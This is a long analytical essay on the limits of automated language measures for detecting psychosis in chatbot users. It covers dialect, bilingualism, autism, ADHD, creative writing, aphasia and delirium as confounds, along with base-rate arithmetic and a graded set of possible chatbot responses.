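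Language cannot be the only cause of these reversals, because Nikzad and colleagues also found higher similarity in patients than in volunteers in many comparisons. *Automated linguistic analysis in youth at clinical high risk for psychosis* (2024) reports that in Turkey, too, similarity between sentences was higher in 62 high-risk people than in 45 healthy controls. The studies also differ in task, stage of illness and method of calculation, all of which could matter.

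Deneault, Dumais and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, citing research in Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese that consistently found similar language impairments in schizophrenia. This is compatible with the other results, since an illness can disturb speech in every language even if a given score detects the disturbance in only some. An older Nigerian study supports this reading. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Methods for Automatic Prediction of Schizophrenia* (Ratana, Sharifzadeh and colleagues, 2019), the study found that patients' speech was less predictable than other people's and that lower predictability went with thought disorder, but it did not conclude that predictability alone could be used for diagnosis.

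### Bilingual patients and learners

Some people seem more disordered in one of their languages than in another. Ratana and colleagues describe studies in which bilingual patients with schizophrenia had milder language problems, or none, when they used their weaker language. Someone speaking a second language may plan each sentence more deliberately, which might hide the disorganisation. Ratana and colleagues write that another study "further supported" this pattern, but that study found more abnormalities in English than in patients' native language. If English was their second language, as seems likely, the result conflicts with the earlier studies. Ratana and colleagues also cite a report that people in an acute psychotic state often could not express themselves in their second language at all.

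These results need not conflict, because the effect could depend on how fluent and how ill a person is. But they make a single message to a chatbot hard to interpret. A disorganised message in English might come from someone who writes clearly in Tagalog, and an orderly one might come from someone whose messages in Tagalog have stopped making sense.

Researchers have often left learners out of the samples they use to develop and test these measures. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* describes a study of derailment with 51 participants, all native speakers of Hebrew. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* analysed clinical speech from 94 people, all native speakers of English. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks* required participants to be fluent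 in Japanese. Leaving learners out makes sense in a study of illness because it removes a confounding factor, but the results are then weak evidence about users who are still learning the language.

A developer also cannot assume that learners will always look more disordered. A beginner might write, "Yesterday I go doctor. He say wait. I wait three week." The grammar would probably raise the perplexity, and the short sentences could lower the coherence score. A more advanced learner often keeps to common words and familiar phrases, which are easy to predict. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven AI-text detectors, many of which treat low perplexity as a sign of a machine. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed about 61 percent of 91 essays by English learners to AI, but made very few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

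A model relying on perplexity scores could therefore misjudge the beginner's mental state. It could also miss a problem in the advanced learner, whose careful phrasing might keep the score low even as the connections between sentences broke down. Adjusting every learner's score in the same direction would make one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

### Separate norms and other remedies

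An apparently simple solution is to judge people against others who speak as they do. Suppose flagging coherence scores below 0.50 wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people who write standard English and 20 percent of healthy people who write another variety. Lowering the cut-off to 0.44 for the second group might reduce its rate to 5 percent too.

To judge users' writing by the norms of their own group, a chatbot has to know which group they belong to. Few users will have told it, and if it guesses from their writing, it is making another inference they did not ask for. In Europe, information about ethnic origin has the same special protection as health data. The guess is also likely to be least reliable when it matters most, because the chatbot would have to decide whether an unusual sentence reflects a dialect, a second language or an illness before knowing which norm to apply.

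Race would be a poor substitute for dialect. Many Black Americans do not use African American English, and many others use it only with some people. In their editorial, Hitczenko and colleagues accept that broad racial categories can hide this variety and reinforce the biases researchers are trying to remove. Fields and colleagues also object to treating race as a yes-or-no variable, but they think ignoring race is not enough. They would rather measure the experiences that race stands in for.

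Using group norms can also cause a model to miss signs of a user's mental state. The National Football League's settlement with former players who had brain injuries allowed assessors to use norms that assumed lower average cognitive scores for Black players, so a Black player could need a worse score than a white player to qualify for compensation. The league agreed in 2021 to stop using these norms. Setting a lower cut-off for coherence for some groups could similarly mean that users in those groups had to become more disorganised before a chatbot detected a change.

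Adjusting for the feature that distorts the score would avoid some of these difficulties. In the study by Hitczenko and colleagues, that feature appeared to be sentence length, which a program can measure without information about the speaker's race. But adjusting for sentence length would not help with a topic-associating story, where the difference is in how the episodes connect.

More varied samples would at least show developers where a measure fails. Corona Hernández, Corcoran and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Processing Markers for Psychosis and Other Psychiatric Disorders*, report that experts at a 2022 workshop agreed on the need for large, diverse samples and more comparisons between languages. Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing ELLIPS*, turn these recommendations into a checklist for researchers who infer psychiatric conditions from language. Its questions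 include whether data in a single language cover enough dialects, accents and multilingual speakers, and whether the researchers have checked performance in each subgroup.

The checklist draws on seven ethical principles and covers six stages of a project, from choosing what to predict to deploying the program. The paper illustrates it with research on autism, where white middle-class boys and men are the easiest people to recruit. The paper proposes the checklist but doesn't test whether following it makes a program fairer. Subgroup testing has a practical advantage over group norms, because volunteers in a study can state their own background and the chatbot never has to guess a user's.

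Better samples alone may not be enough. Fields and colleagues cite research in which models trained only on data from Black people still predicted less accurately for them than for white people. That research did not concern speech, but it suggests that representation does not guarantee equal accuracy. A larger and more varied sample also would not correct the diagnoses in the hypothetical clinic above.

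Comparing a person's writing with their own earlier writing looks more promising, because it requires no group label. Deneault and colleagues describe a study that collected speech from 47 people with severe mental illness over 4 to 14 months. Models trained separately on each person's speech had a correlation of 0.78 with clinicians' ratings of their overall state. But the models used people's choice of words and the sound of their voices, so the form of typed messages may not work as well. Chatbot companies would also usually lack clinicians' ratings to train on.

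People also change how they write from one situation to another. A nurse might use standard English when she asks a chatbot to tidy up her shift reports, then African American English when she writes about a row with her mother. A student from Manila might write about chemistry in English and about being homesick in a mixture of English and Tagalog. In both cases the language would change when the subject became more personal, so a program that looks for departures from a user's normal style could mistake the change for a sign of illness.

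## Neurodivergence, creative writing and other causes of loose association

Autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can affect how a person moves from one idea to the next. This is closer to what clinicians mean by loose association than the effects of dialect or speaking a second language, which are mostly on words and grammar. A novelist may also deliberately move between loosely connected ideas, as may someone who is having a stroke and doesn't notice they are doing it.

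### Thought-disorder scores in autism and ADHD

Most of the evidence on autism and ADHD comes from children. Researchers often use the Kiddie Formal Thought Disorder Rating Scale, for which a child listens to two recorded stories, answers questions about them and makes up a story. Raters count illogical statements and loose associations, which here means switching to an unrelated topic without preparing the listener. They adjust the counts for how much the child said.

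Van der Gaag, Caplan and colleagues used this scale with 72 Dutch children in *A Controlled Study Of Formal Thought Disorder in Children with Autism* (2005). One group had multiple complex developmental disorder, a proposed diagnosis for children who resemble autistic children but also have severe anxieties and imaginations that can blur their sense of reality.

| Group | Children | Average total score | Made at least one loose association |
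|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 14 | 0.55 | 71% |
| Multiple complex developmental disorder | 20 | 0.46 | 65% |
| ADHD | 13 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Anxiety disorder | 10 | 0.11 | 0% |
| No diagnosis | 15 | 0.04 | 0% |

Some of the overlap with psychosis is a matter of terminology. Van der Gaag and colleagues point out that thought-disorder researchers use "loose association" to mean poor topic maintenance, a common language difficulty in autism. They conclude that the high scores reflect communication problems and not early psychosis, but their study could not establish this because it included no children with psychosis and had no follow-up. The conclusion is least secure for the second group in the table, because in earlier research up to 17 percent of people with that diagnosis met the criteria for schizophrenia as adults.

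The autistic children also had an average verbal IQ of 85, compared with 105 for the children with no diagnosis, and children with lower verbal IQs tended to make more loose associations. *Formal Thought Disorder and Executive Functioning in Children and Adolescents* (Ziermans, Swaab and colleagues, 2017) compared 50 autistic participants with 56 others of similar age and IQ and found a much smaller gap. The average total score was 0.13 for the autistic participants and 0.09 for the comparison group. Only 4 percent of the autistic participants, and none of the others, were above the clinical cut-off for loose associations. On the total score, 26 percent of the autistic participants exceeded the cut-off, but so did 14 percent of the comparison group, whom the researchers had screened for psychiatric problems.

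The two groups differed more in their self-reports. On average, the autistic participants agreed with 4.5 of nine statements such as "People sometimes find it hard to understand what I am saying", and the comparison group agreed with 2.7. The autistic participants may have been describing how listeners react to them more than how disorganised their speech was.

A smaller study, *Formal Thought Disorder and the Autism Spectrum* (Solomon, Ozonoff and colleagues, 2008), did find significantly more loose associations in autistic participants aged 8 to 17. These correlated with autistic communication symptoms and with parents' reports of stress and anxiety. The pattern may be different in autistic adults. Ziermans and colleagues describe two small, older studies in which autistic adults had more poverty of speech or content than adults with schizophrenia, but less derailment.

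*Thought Disorder in Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (Caplan, Guthrie et al., 2001) compared 115 children with ADHD, 88 with schizophrenia and 190 with neither. Both clinical groups showed thought disorder, but it was milder and took fewer forms in ADHD. Of the two groups, only the children with ADHD showed an association between thought disorder and IQ, attention and working memory. One plausible explanation is that a child with ADHD forgets how they meant to finish a sentence, or what the listener already knows.

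### Software that must choose between diagnoses

Most diagnostic speech software has to distinguish patients with one diagnosis from healthy volunteers, which is easier than distinguishing one diagnosis from another. In *Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*, Hansen, Rocca and colleagues (2023) tried both tasks with recordings of Danish adults describing short films of moving triangles. The sample included 46 people with autism, 106 with schizophrenia and 67 with depression.

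The best programs reached F1 scores of 0.54 to 0.75 for autism and 0.71 to 0.83 for schizophrenia when distinguishing people with one diagnosis from matched controls. When they chose among all the diagnoses, the scores fell to 0.35 to 0.44 for autism and 0.15 to 0.66 for schizophrenia. The best text program labelled too many people as having schizophrenia or depression and rarely predicted autism. The test set included only six autistic people, so this pattern of errors could be chance. The general drop in scores is more convincing, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that programs trained on one diagnosis may learn signs that several conditions share.

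Semantic coherence separates autism from schizophrenia even less well, at least on Reddit. *Reduced speech coherence in psychosis-related social media forum posts* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2024) scored more than a million posts. After adjustment for features such as length and emotional tone, average coherence was 0.253 in the schizophrenia forum, 0.255 in the autism forum, 0.259 in the ADHD forum and 0.276 in a control group of general forums. These averages are a poor guide to any single post. By a rough calculation, a random post from the schizophrenia forum would be less coherent than one from the control group about 58 percent of the time, and less coherent than one from the autism forum about 51 percent of the time.

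Plank and Zlomuzica interpret their results as a sign that coherence falls as psychotic symptoms become more common. But they cite a study that found no increased risk of psychotic symptoms in ADHD, and their ADHD forum had the same average coherence as their bipolar forum. Anyone can post in these forums, including worried relatives, so the averages do not describe patients. When users of the autism, ADHD and schizophrenia forums wrote about other subjects elsewhere on Reddit, their coherence did not differ significantly.

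People's ratings of their own speech overlap in a similar way. Saga, Tanaka and Nakamura (2023), in *Computational analyses of linguistic features with schizophrenic and autistic traits*, gave questionnaires to Japanese adults recruited online. Self-rated odd speech correlated at 0.32 with autistic traits and at 0.28 with schizotypal traits, which resemble mild symptoms of psychosis. The correlation with autistic traits was slightly higher even though the questions about odd speech were part of the schizotypal questionnaire, which should have raised the other correlation. The researchers did not check whether any participants had a diagnosis.

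### Leaps that depend on unshared context

A reply that seems disconnected to a listener can make sense to the speaker. Suppose a chatbot asks whether a user still wants to paint the kitchen this weekend, and the user replies, "No, the dog's got her stitches out on Tuesday." The dog is recovering in the kitchen, and the user doesn't want her near the fumes. The user's partner would understand the reply immediately, but a listener who didn't know where the dog was recovering would hear two unrelated facts. A user who misjudges what the listener knows may often leave out this kind of explanation.

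Coherence scores can miss such links even in a well-known story. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people produced narratives, including retellings of Cinderella. "Cinderella wears a ballgown" and "A carriage made of food" describe neighbouring events but had a similarity of only about 0.25. The ballgown sentence had a similarity of about 0.75 with "Cinderella wears rags", which belongs to a different part of the story.

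Nour and colleagues dealt with this by training a program to match each sentence to one of eight events in the story. Distances in the space this produced helped predict how long participants paused between words, even after the researchers controlled for raw similarity. But the method works because the researchers knew which story people were telling, whereas a chatbot would have to work that out from the messages it is trying to score.

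Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other in both directions, and called this the double empathy problem. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested one version of the idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people preserved the details about as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more of them. In a larger 2025 study of 311 participants, the researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The idea remains plausible, but passing on a prepared story is a poor test of whether people can follow each other's leaps between ideas in ordinary conversation.

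Some autistic people describe being misread much as Milton does. In *Sharing the Canopy*, a writer called Chloe recalls the diagnostic language of "impairment" in communication and answers, "I was communicating. They just weren't listening in my language." Embrace Autism's *Autism and psychosis misattributions* explains that a clinician may also mistake an autistic person's sensitive hearing for hallucination. *The experiences of autistic adults* (Tamilson, Eccles and Shaw, 2024) reports interviews with ten autistic adults who were first diagnosed with borderline personality disorder. They said that the label carried stigma and could suggest that people were to blame for behaving differently. These accounts explain why an autistic user might react badly to another wrong diagnosis, this time from a chatbot, though they cannot show how often a conversational leap leads to one.

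Mistaking psychosis for autism is also dangerous. The University of Southampton's *Autism and Psychosis* cites a review of 63 studies, which found autistic people were about seven times as likely as others to have a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Yet many clinicians in early-psychosis clinics attribute autistic patients' hallucinations and delusions to autism, according to The Transmitter's *Signs of psychosis in people with autism warrant serious concern*. In *My Story*, an autistic person describes a psychiatrist who believed autistic people could not have schizophrenia and quickly agreed to change the writer's medication. The writer became very unwell with psychosis and spent several months in and out of hospital.

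A user who says "I'm autistic, I jump about" has given a good reason for their style, but a chatbot should not treat it as proof that nothing else is wrong. Clinicians can look for other symptoms. *Rethinking childhood-onset schizophrenia* finds it unlikely that bizarre thinking in children with both schizophrenia and a neurodevelopmental condition just reflects how they communicate, partly because all the children also had clear psychotic symptoms, including hallucinations. A chatbot that has only a user's disjointed messages lacks this kind of evidence.

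### Semantic distance as a creativity score

Creativity researchers use almost the same calculations as psychosis researchers, but they treat distance as a good sign. In the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021), a person lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The program takes the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs, and calculates:

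score = 100 × the average of (1 − cos(a, b)) over all 21 pairs

A list that starts "cup, mug, saucer" would score low, and one that starts "mug, glacier, tax" would score high. People with higher scores tended to do better on other creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an ordinary object.

"Forward flow", from a 2019 paper by Kurt Gray and colleagues, is closer to a measure of derailment. A person begins with a given word and keeps writing down whatever comes to mind next. The program measures how far each thought is from every earlier thought, averages those distances, and then averages the results:

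forward flow = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (average distance of thought n from thoughts 1 to n − 1), for n = 2 to N

The earlier sentences about the train to Leeds, the cold soup and the salt show how close semantic coherence and forward flow are. The second sentence is at a distance of 0.2 from the first. The third is 1 from the first and 0.4 from the second, an average of 0.7. Forward flow is therefore (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45. A speaker who said only that they had caught trains would have a coherence of 1 and a forward flow of 0, so they would seem both perfectly organised and completely uncreative.

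Gray and colleagues found that forward flow, a measure of movement between subjects, was higher in students who did well on creativity tests, and in actors and entrepreneurs. It also predicted creative achievement when calculated from celebrities' Twitter posts. A program built to detect tangentiality might have flagged the same movement as a symptom.

Derailment is still different from creative talent. People doing the creativity tasks are told to jump between ideas, while a patient whose speech derails is usually trying to answer a question. A random list of nouns would also score well on the Divergent Association Task, because the score ignores whether a combination is useful. But a chatbot that measures only the distance between words cannot distinguish creative association from derailment.

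Before Andreasen defined the kinds of disordered speech, she and Powers asked creative writers, patients with mania and patients with schizophrenia to sort everyday objects into groups and explain their choices (*Creativity and Psychosis*, 1975). The writers sorted more like the manic patients than like the patients with schizophrenia. Writers and manic patients both tended to put many objects together, using broad or shifting ideas of what belonged. But the writers seemed to have more control over their associations, while the manic patients more often gave bizarre or personal reasons. The study was small and tested sorting rather than writing, but it suggests that breadth of association is a poor guide to illness without some evidence of how well the person controls it.

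### A page of fiction without its cover

Suppose a user pastes this invented passage, written in the manner of a modernist novel, into a new chat:

> Eleven, and the bells still quarrelling. Butter, she must get butter, yellow as the dress Nora wore to the station, and the window stuck, it was the damp, he never waved. Gulls. What do gulls do at night? Eleven already and not a scrap of butter in the house.

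Someone who found this passage in a paperback would not worry about the writer, because the cover shows that it is creative writing. In a chat, "Here's my opening, is it too sentimental?" would make that equally clear. But people often paste text with no explanation, or with one they gave 20 messages earlier.

An editor might also have seen the previous draft. If it ended at "Gulls" and the writer then added two sentences to bring back the butter and the hour, the editor would know that the writer had noticed the drift and decided how to end it. Most of this revision happens before the text reaches a chatbot. But a user who asks for help with several drafts shows how the text changed, which makes a long editing session much easier to interpret than a single paste.

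The passage contains some evidence of control, though it is weaker than it looks. "Yellow" connects the butter to the dress, the dress leads to the station, and the ending returns to the beginning. But the links were also easy to see in the letter that Bleuler's patient wrote to his mother, and people with schizophrenia may return to a subject repeatedly without meaning to.

The last cue is how the user answers a question. If the chatbot asks who Nora is, the writer might reply, "Her sister. We find out in chapter three that she never came back." Someone whose speech is derailing might start with Nora and move on to dresses, dye and the price of lemons. This is the most useful of the four cues in chat, because the chatbot can get it with one message. A clear answer still doesn't prove that the user is well, since a person can be manic while writing a novel.

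Playful language causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. "The moon is a damp biscuit and I demand a refund" could come from someone amusing a child, testing the chatbot or playing a surrealist word game. Such messages are often only jokes, and a user who has to explain one probably won't enjoy it much.

### Temporary and medical causes

Many things besides a word dropped in dictation can disorganise a person's writing. Most are easier to tell apart by their timing and by other symptoms than by the writing alone.

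| Cause | Usual timing | What helps to distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol or drugs | Begins soon after use and wears off | Recent use, slurring or unusually bad typing |
| Lost sleep | Follows one or more bad nights | The person feels tired and improves after sleeping, whereas someone with mania may sleep little and feel full of energy |
| Grief or panic | Follows a loss, or builds within minutes | The jumps keep returning to one event or fear |
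| Aphasia | Usually sudden, if a stroke is the cause | Wrong or invented words, and often trouble understanding other people |
| Dementia | Develops over months or years | Repeated questions, forgotten events and difficulty finding words |
| Delirium | Develops over hours or days and fluctuates | Poor attention, with drowsiness or agitation |

These causes can overlap with psychosis or lead to it. In a 1999 study, Caleb Adler and colleagues gave healthy volunteers ketamine, which produced thought disorder similar to that of patients with schizophrenia, as measured on Andreasen's scale. The effects of one dose pass quickly, but drugs can set off a longer psychotic episode, and lost sleep can trigger mania.

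Evidence linking distress to loose associations is mixed. Solomon and colleagues linked loose associations to stress and anxiety in autistic children, but van der Gaag and colleagues found no loose associations in ten children with anxiety disorders. Saga and colleagues had participants record themselves talking about several subjects. Software predicted the participants' self-rated odd speech best when they described a negative memory, but the correlation was only 0.26. None of these researchers studied people who had just been bereaved or were having a panic attack.

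### Schizophrenia and Wernicke's aphasia

The most serious error may be mistaking Wernicke's aphasia for schizophrenia. In this aphasia, damage to a language area of the brain, often from a stroke, leaves a person speaking fluently but making little sense. Limb weakness, a familiar warning sign of stroke, is often absent. Van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), in *From thought to language*, cite earlier work in which experts reading transcripts often made this mistake, and warn that making it in hospital can delay treatment for a stroke.

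Their study tested whether software could do better, using transcripts from 34 people with Wernicke's aphasia and 27 with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders. A program that combined measures of grammar, similarity of meaning and repetition told the two groups apart with 93 percent accuracy. The people with aphasia repeated words more and used more pronouns and fewer nouns.

However, the two sets of transcripts came from different research projects, each with its own healthy volunteers. The same kind of program could tell the two groups of volunteers apart with 96 percent accuracy, so it must have been detecting something other than illness, such as age or the way each project transcribed speech. The people with aphasia averaged 66 years old, and those with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders averaged 24.

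van der Zande and colleagues therefore put more trust in a second test, in which they gave single answers to a language model that they had not trained on either collection. It was right 79 percent of the time, or 76 percent when the prompt described how each group typically speaks. This is better evidence of a real difference, although what people talked about could still have revealed their age. Most of the participants with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders also had only mild language problems. The study therefore says little about severe word salad, which is where doctors have the most trouble.

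The model did much worse, at about 64 percent, at distinguishing people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders from healthy volunteers. A chatbot has to make that harder distinction with nearly every user, and also account for all the other causes in the table.

Aphasia can appear in typed messages too. *Dystextia* (2012), a case report by Ravi, Rao and Klein, describes a pregnant woman whose husband texted her about the baby's due date. Her replies included "every where thinging days nighing". He realised something was wrong, and doctors found she had had a stroke.

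### When something is wrong, but not psychosis

A chatbot that judged that woman's speech to be disorganised from her texts would have been correct. But if it had then suggested a calming exercise and an appointment with a therapist, she could have lost some of the few hours in which doctors can give drugs to dissolve a clot. Advice to see a doctor this week may be sensible for someone whose thinking has grown disordered over months, but it is dangerous for someone who suddenly became confused that day.

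Delirium carries the same risk. It is a medical emergency whose causes include infection, low oxygen, drug reactions and alcohol withdrawal. Under the Confusion Assessment Method, a widely used checklist, hospital staff identify delirium when a patient has a sudden or fluctuating change in mental state and poor attention, plus either disorganised thinking or an altered level of consciousness. An older man with a chest infection might send messages that would score much like those of a young man with psychosis, but the older man would need a doctor that day.

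Dementia is less urgent, but a chatbot could misread it for longer. *Semantic Coherence Markers for the Early Diagnosis of the Alzheimer Disease* (2023) investigates perplexity, a measure also used in psychosis research, as an early sign of Alzheimer's disease. The results depended heavily on the choice of model. With one older type of neural network, the standard deviation of the scores was often larger than their average. A high score from such a model would be weak evidence of any illness, and even weaker evidence of a particular one.

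Comparing a person's writing with their earlier writing can help detect a change, but it doesn't explain the change. In 2005, Peter Garrard and colleagues compared three of Iris Murdoch's novels and found a poorer vocabulary in the last, which she wrote shortly before doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease. They could interpret this decline because they already knew her diagnosis. A chatbot that detected a similar decline in a user's messages would have no diagnosis to explain it.

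Asking "When did this start?" would often reveal more than another coherence score, but the people who most need to answer may be unable to. Someone with delirium may lose track of the question, and someone with Wernicke's aphasia may not understand it or realise that their own words make no sense. A relative can often answer for them, but the chatbot usually has only the user's messages.

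## What a flag means when cases are rare, and what it can justify

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because a small error rate among the many people without the condition can produce far more false flags than correct ones. How often flags are correct partly determines what a chatbot can justifiably do about them.

### From accuracy to the chance of illness

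The share of flagged people who are true cases is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and also on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. If the base rate is r, the detector correctly flags a share of all users equal to sensitivity × r. It wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − r). So:

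PPV = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent is the base rate, then among one million weekly users, 700 are unwell and 999,300 are well. A detector with 80 percent sensitivity finds 560 of the 700 and misses 140. The number of false flags depends on the detector's specificity.

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
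|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 560 | 49,965 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 560 | 9,993 | 5.3% |
| 99.9% | 560 | 999 | 36% |

With 800 million weekly users, 95 percent specificity would mean about 40 million false flags a week.

The same detector would look excellent in a study where half the participants were patients. Among 500 patients and 500 volunteers, it would correctly flag 400 patients and wrongly flag 25 volunteers, a PPV of 94 percent.

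*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, includes a real example of this gap. In a Turkish study by Cansel's team, 45 percent of the 218 participants had attempted suicide. In an American study by Coley's team, 0.7 percent of about 530,000 outpatients harmed themselves. Both algorithms were 6.2 times as likely to flag a true case as a non-case, so a flag was equally strong evidence in each study. But 83.5 percent of the flags were correct in the Turkish study and only 4.0 percent in the American one.

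OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates, which describes a trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). OpenAI writes that for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". This is an understatement, because a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

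### How far to trust the 0.07 percent

OpenAI's figure is an estimate based on "possible signs" rather than diagnoses. These signs include what users claim and perhaps how they write. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent also comes from a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose the detector caught 80 percent of unwell users and wrongly flagged just 0.05 percent of well ones. The true rate would then be only about 0.025 percent. If instead it made almost no false flags but missed half the unwell users, the true rate would be 0.14 percent. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected for such errors. At 95 percent specificity, the PPV would be about 0.4 percent with the lower rate and 2.2 percent with the higher one, so most flags would be wrong in either case.

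The assumed 80 percent sensitivity is generous for a detector that looks only at form. If a quarter of the unwell users write in a disorganised way, a detector that caught all of that quarter would find 175 people, and about 0.3 percent of its flags would be right. The interview software described earlier, with 86 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity, would do about as badly, wrongly flagging almost 160,000 of the million users.

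The ratio of false alarms to correct predictions also depends on the time period. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, modelled predictions of suicide among people who had just left a psychiatric hospital. A typical assessment would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, but about 660 over a single week, because far fewer people die in a week. A chatbot that tried to predict who would need hospital this week would have the same difficulty. Detecting who is already unwell is easier, since an episode can last for months.

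### Adding more evidence

A single flag is only a starting point, and more evidence can make illness much more likely. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a user is unwell are 700 to 999,300, or about 1 to 1,428. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

The odds become 16 to 1,428, or about 1 to 89, which is the same 1.1 percent as before. A second flag of the same quality would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the chance of illness to about 15 percent. A third would raise it to 74 percent. A developer who waited for all three flags would miss nearly half of the 700 unwell users, since only about 358 would trigger every one.

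Multiplying in this way is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that a well user who triggers one is no more likely than other well users to trigger the next. That is rarely true of one person's writing. If a user's dialect, ADHD or novel draft causes a false flag in May, it will probably cause another in June, so forty muddled messages from one person can be little more evidence than one. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged users trigger a second flag, along with 90 percent of the correctly flagged ones. That leaves 504 true flags and almost 25,000 false ones, and the chance of illness rises from 1.1 percent to just 2 percent.

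Different kinds of evidence should help more. For example, a user might write less clearly than last month, mention that they have barely slept since Sunday, and claim that a newsreader is answering their thoughts. Even these signals can share a cause, since a bereavement can disturb both sleep and writing, but the user's usual writing style cannot explain all of them.

A developer can also raise the base rate by running the detector only for people at higher risk. Suppose that people with a history of mania can choose to turn it on, and that in a given week 5 percent of those who do are becoming unwell. The same detector with 95 percent specificity would then be correct for about 46 percent of the people it flagged, compared with 1.1 percent when it ran on all users.

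### When acting does more good than harm

A low PPV does not settle whether to act. Doctors often treat people for a disease they probably do not have, because the disease is dangerous and the treatment is mild. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be to justify treatment. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the idea also applies to other decisions, such as referring a patient elsewhere.

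Let p be the chance that the person is unwell, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they are not. Then:

expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the rule:

act if p > C / (B + C)

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is harm. In both versions B is a net benefit, so if a suggestion to see a doctor frightens some unwell users away, that harm reduces B.

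At a PPV of 1.1 percent, B must be about 89 times C, because there are 89 false flags for each true one. The required ratio falls to about 18 at 99 percent specificity and 1.8 at 99.9 percent.

A message from a chatbot does not end a psychotic episode, but it may lead some users to start treatment sooner. Suppose it does so for one in 100 unwell users who see a suggestion to get help. Then B is only a hundredth of the value of earlier treatment, so for B to be 89 times the harm to one well user, earlier treatment must be worth 8,900 times that harm. It might well be worth mildly annoying 8,900 well users, but it is much less clearly worth telling them that they may be psychotic.

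Researchers on suicide disagree about how much a low PPV matters. Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine-learning predictions are too inaccurate either for screening or for choosing whom to treat first. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already argued against earlier critics that no PPV is too low in itself, because the acceptable level depends on what is done for the patients who are flagged. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care which found that, at a specificity of 95 percent, making a safety plan with flagged patients and telephoning them would be cost-effective if at least 0.8 percent of them went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7 percent.

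By that standard, 1.1 percent would justify one intervention and not the other. The figures do not transfer directly to chatbots, because they concern suicide attempts and compare health benefits with the cost of care, whereas much of C here is distress, lost privacy or lost trust. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also know of no trial that measured whether using a suicide prediction model improved patients' outcomes. Still, whether a flag justifies acting depends on the intervention, so "should the chatbot act on a flag?" can't be answered without specifying the action.

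They also prefer a probability to a yes-or-no flag. A cut-off can treat two people with nearly identical scores differently, and it treats a borderline case the same as an extreme one. With a probability, a chatbot could ask a question at one level and suggest help only at a much higher one. The probabilities would have to be well calibrated, so that about 5 in 100 users given a probability of 5 percent were unwell. A developer could check this only with clinical assessments.

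### A ladder of responses

The responses below run roughly from mildest to most serious. Their benefits and harms are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Response | Benefit if the user is unwell (B) | Harm if the user is well (C) | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what they meant | A more useful reply, and a chance to say what is wrong | A few seconds, unless it happens often | Yes, once they answer |
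| Write more plainly | A reply they can follow | Slight condescension | Yes, in the next reply |
| Do not endorse a doubtful claim | Less encouragement for a delusion | Discouragement, if the claim is true | Mostly, by admitting the mistake |
| Mention support | Possibly earlier help | Annoyance, offence or distrust | Not fully, though the user can ignore it |
| Switch models | A safer reply, if the other model is better | An unexplained change in tone or quality | Yes, by switching back |
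| Keep a note | A pattern that one chat would not reveal | A false record that affects later replies | Only if someone finds and deletes it |
| Alert another person | Help from someone who can visit | Exposure, a damaged relationship or, rarely, a police visit | No |

An unclear message or an unsupported claim is reason enough for a model to ask for clarification, write plainly and avoid endorsing claims, whatever the chance that the user is ill. A developer could therefore adopt all three practices without building a detector of illness.

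A flagged user's answer to a question is also evidence. Suppose 90 percent of wrongly flagged users explain themselves clearly when asked, compared with 30 percent of unwell ones. Among flagged users who don't, the chance of illness rises from 1.1 to about 7 percent. That is still low, but few other signals are as easy to get.

Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models not to reinforce ungrounded beliefs, but Anthropic also tells Claude to try answering an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

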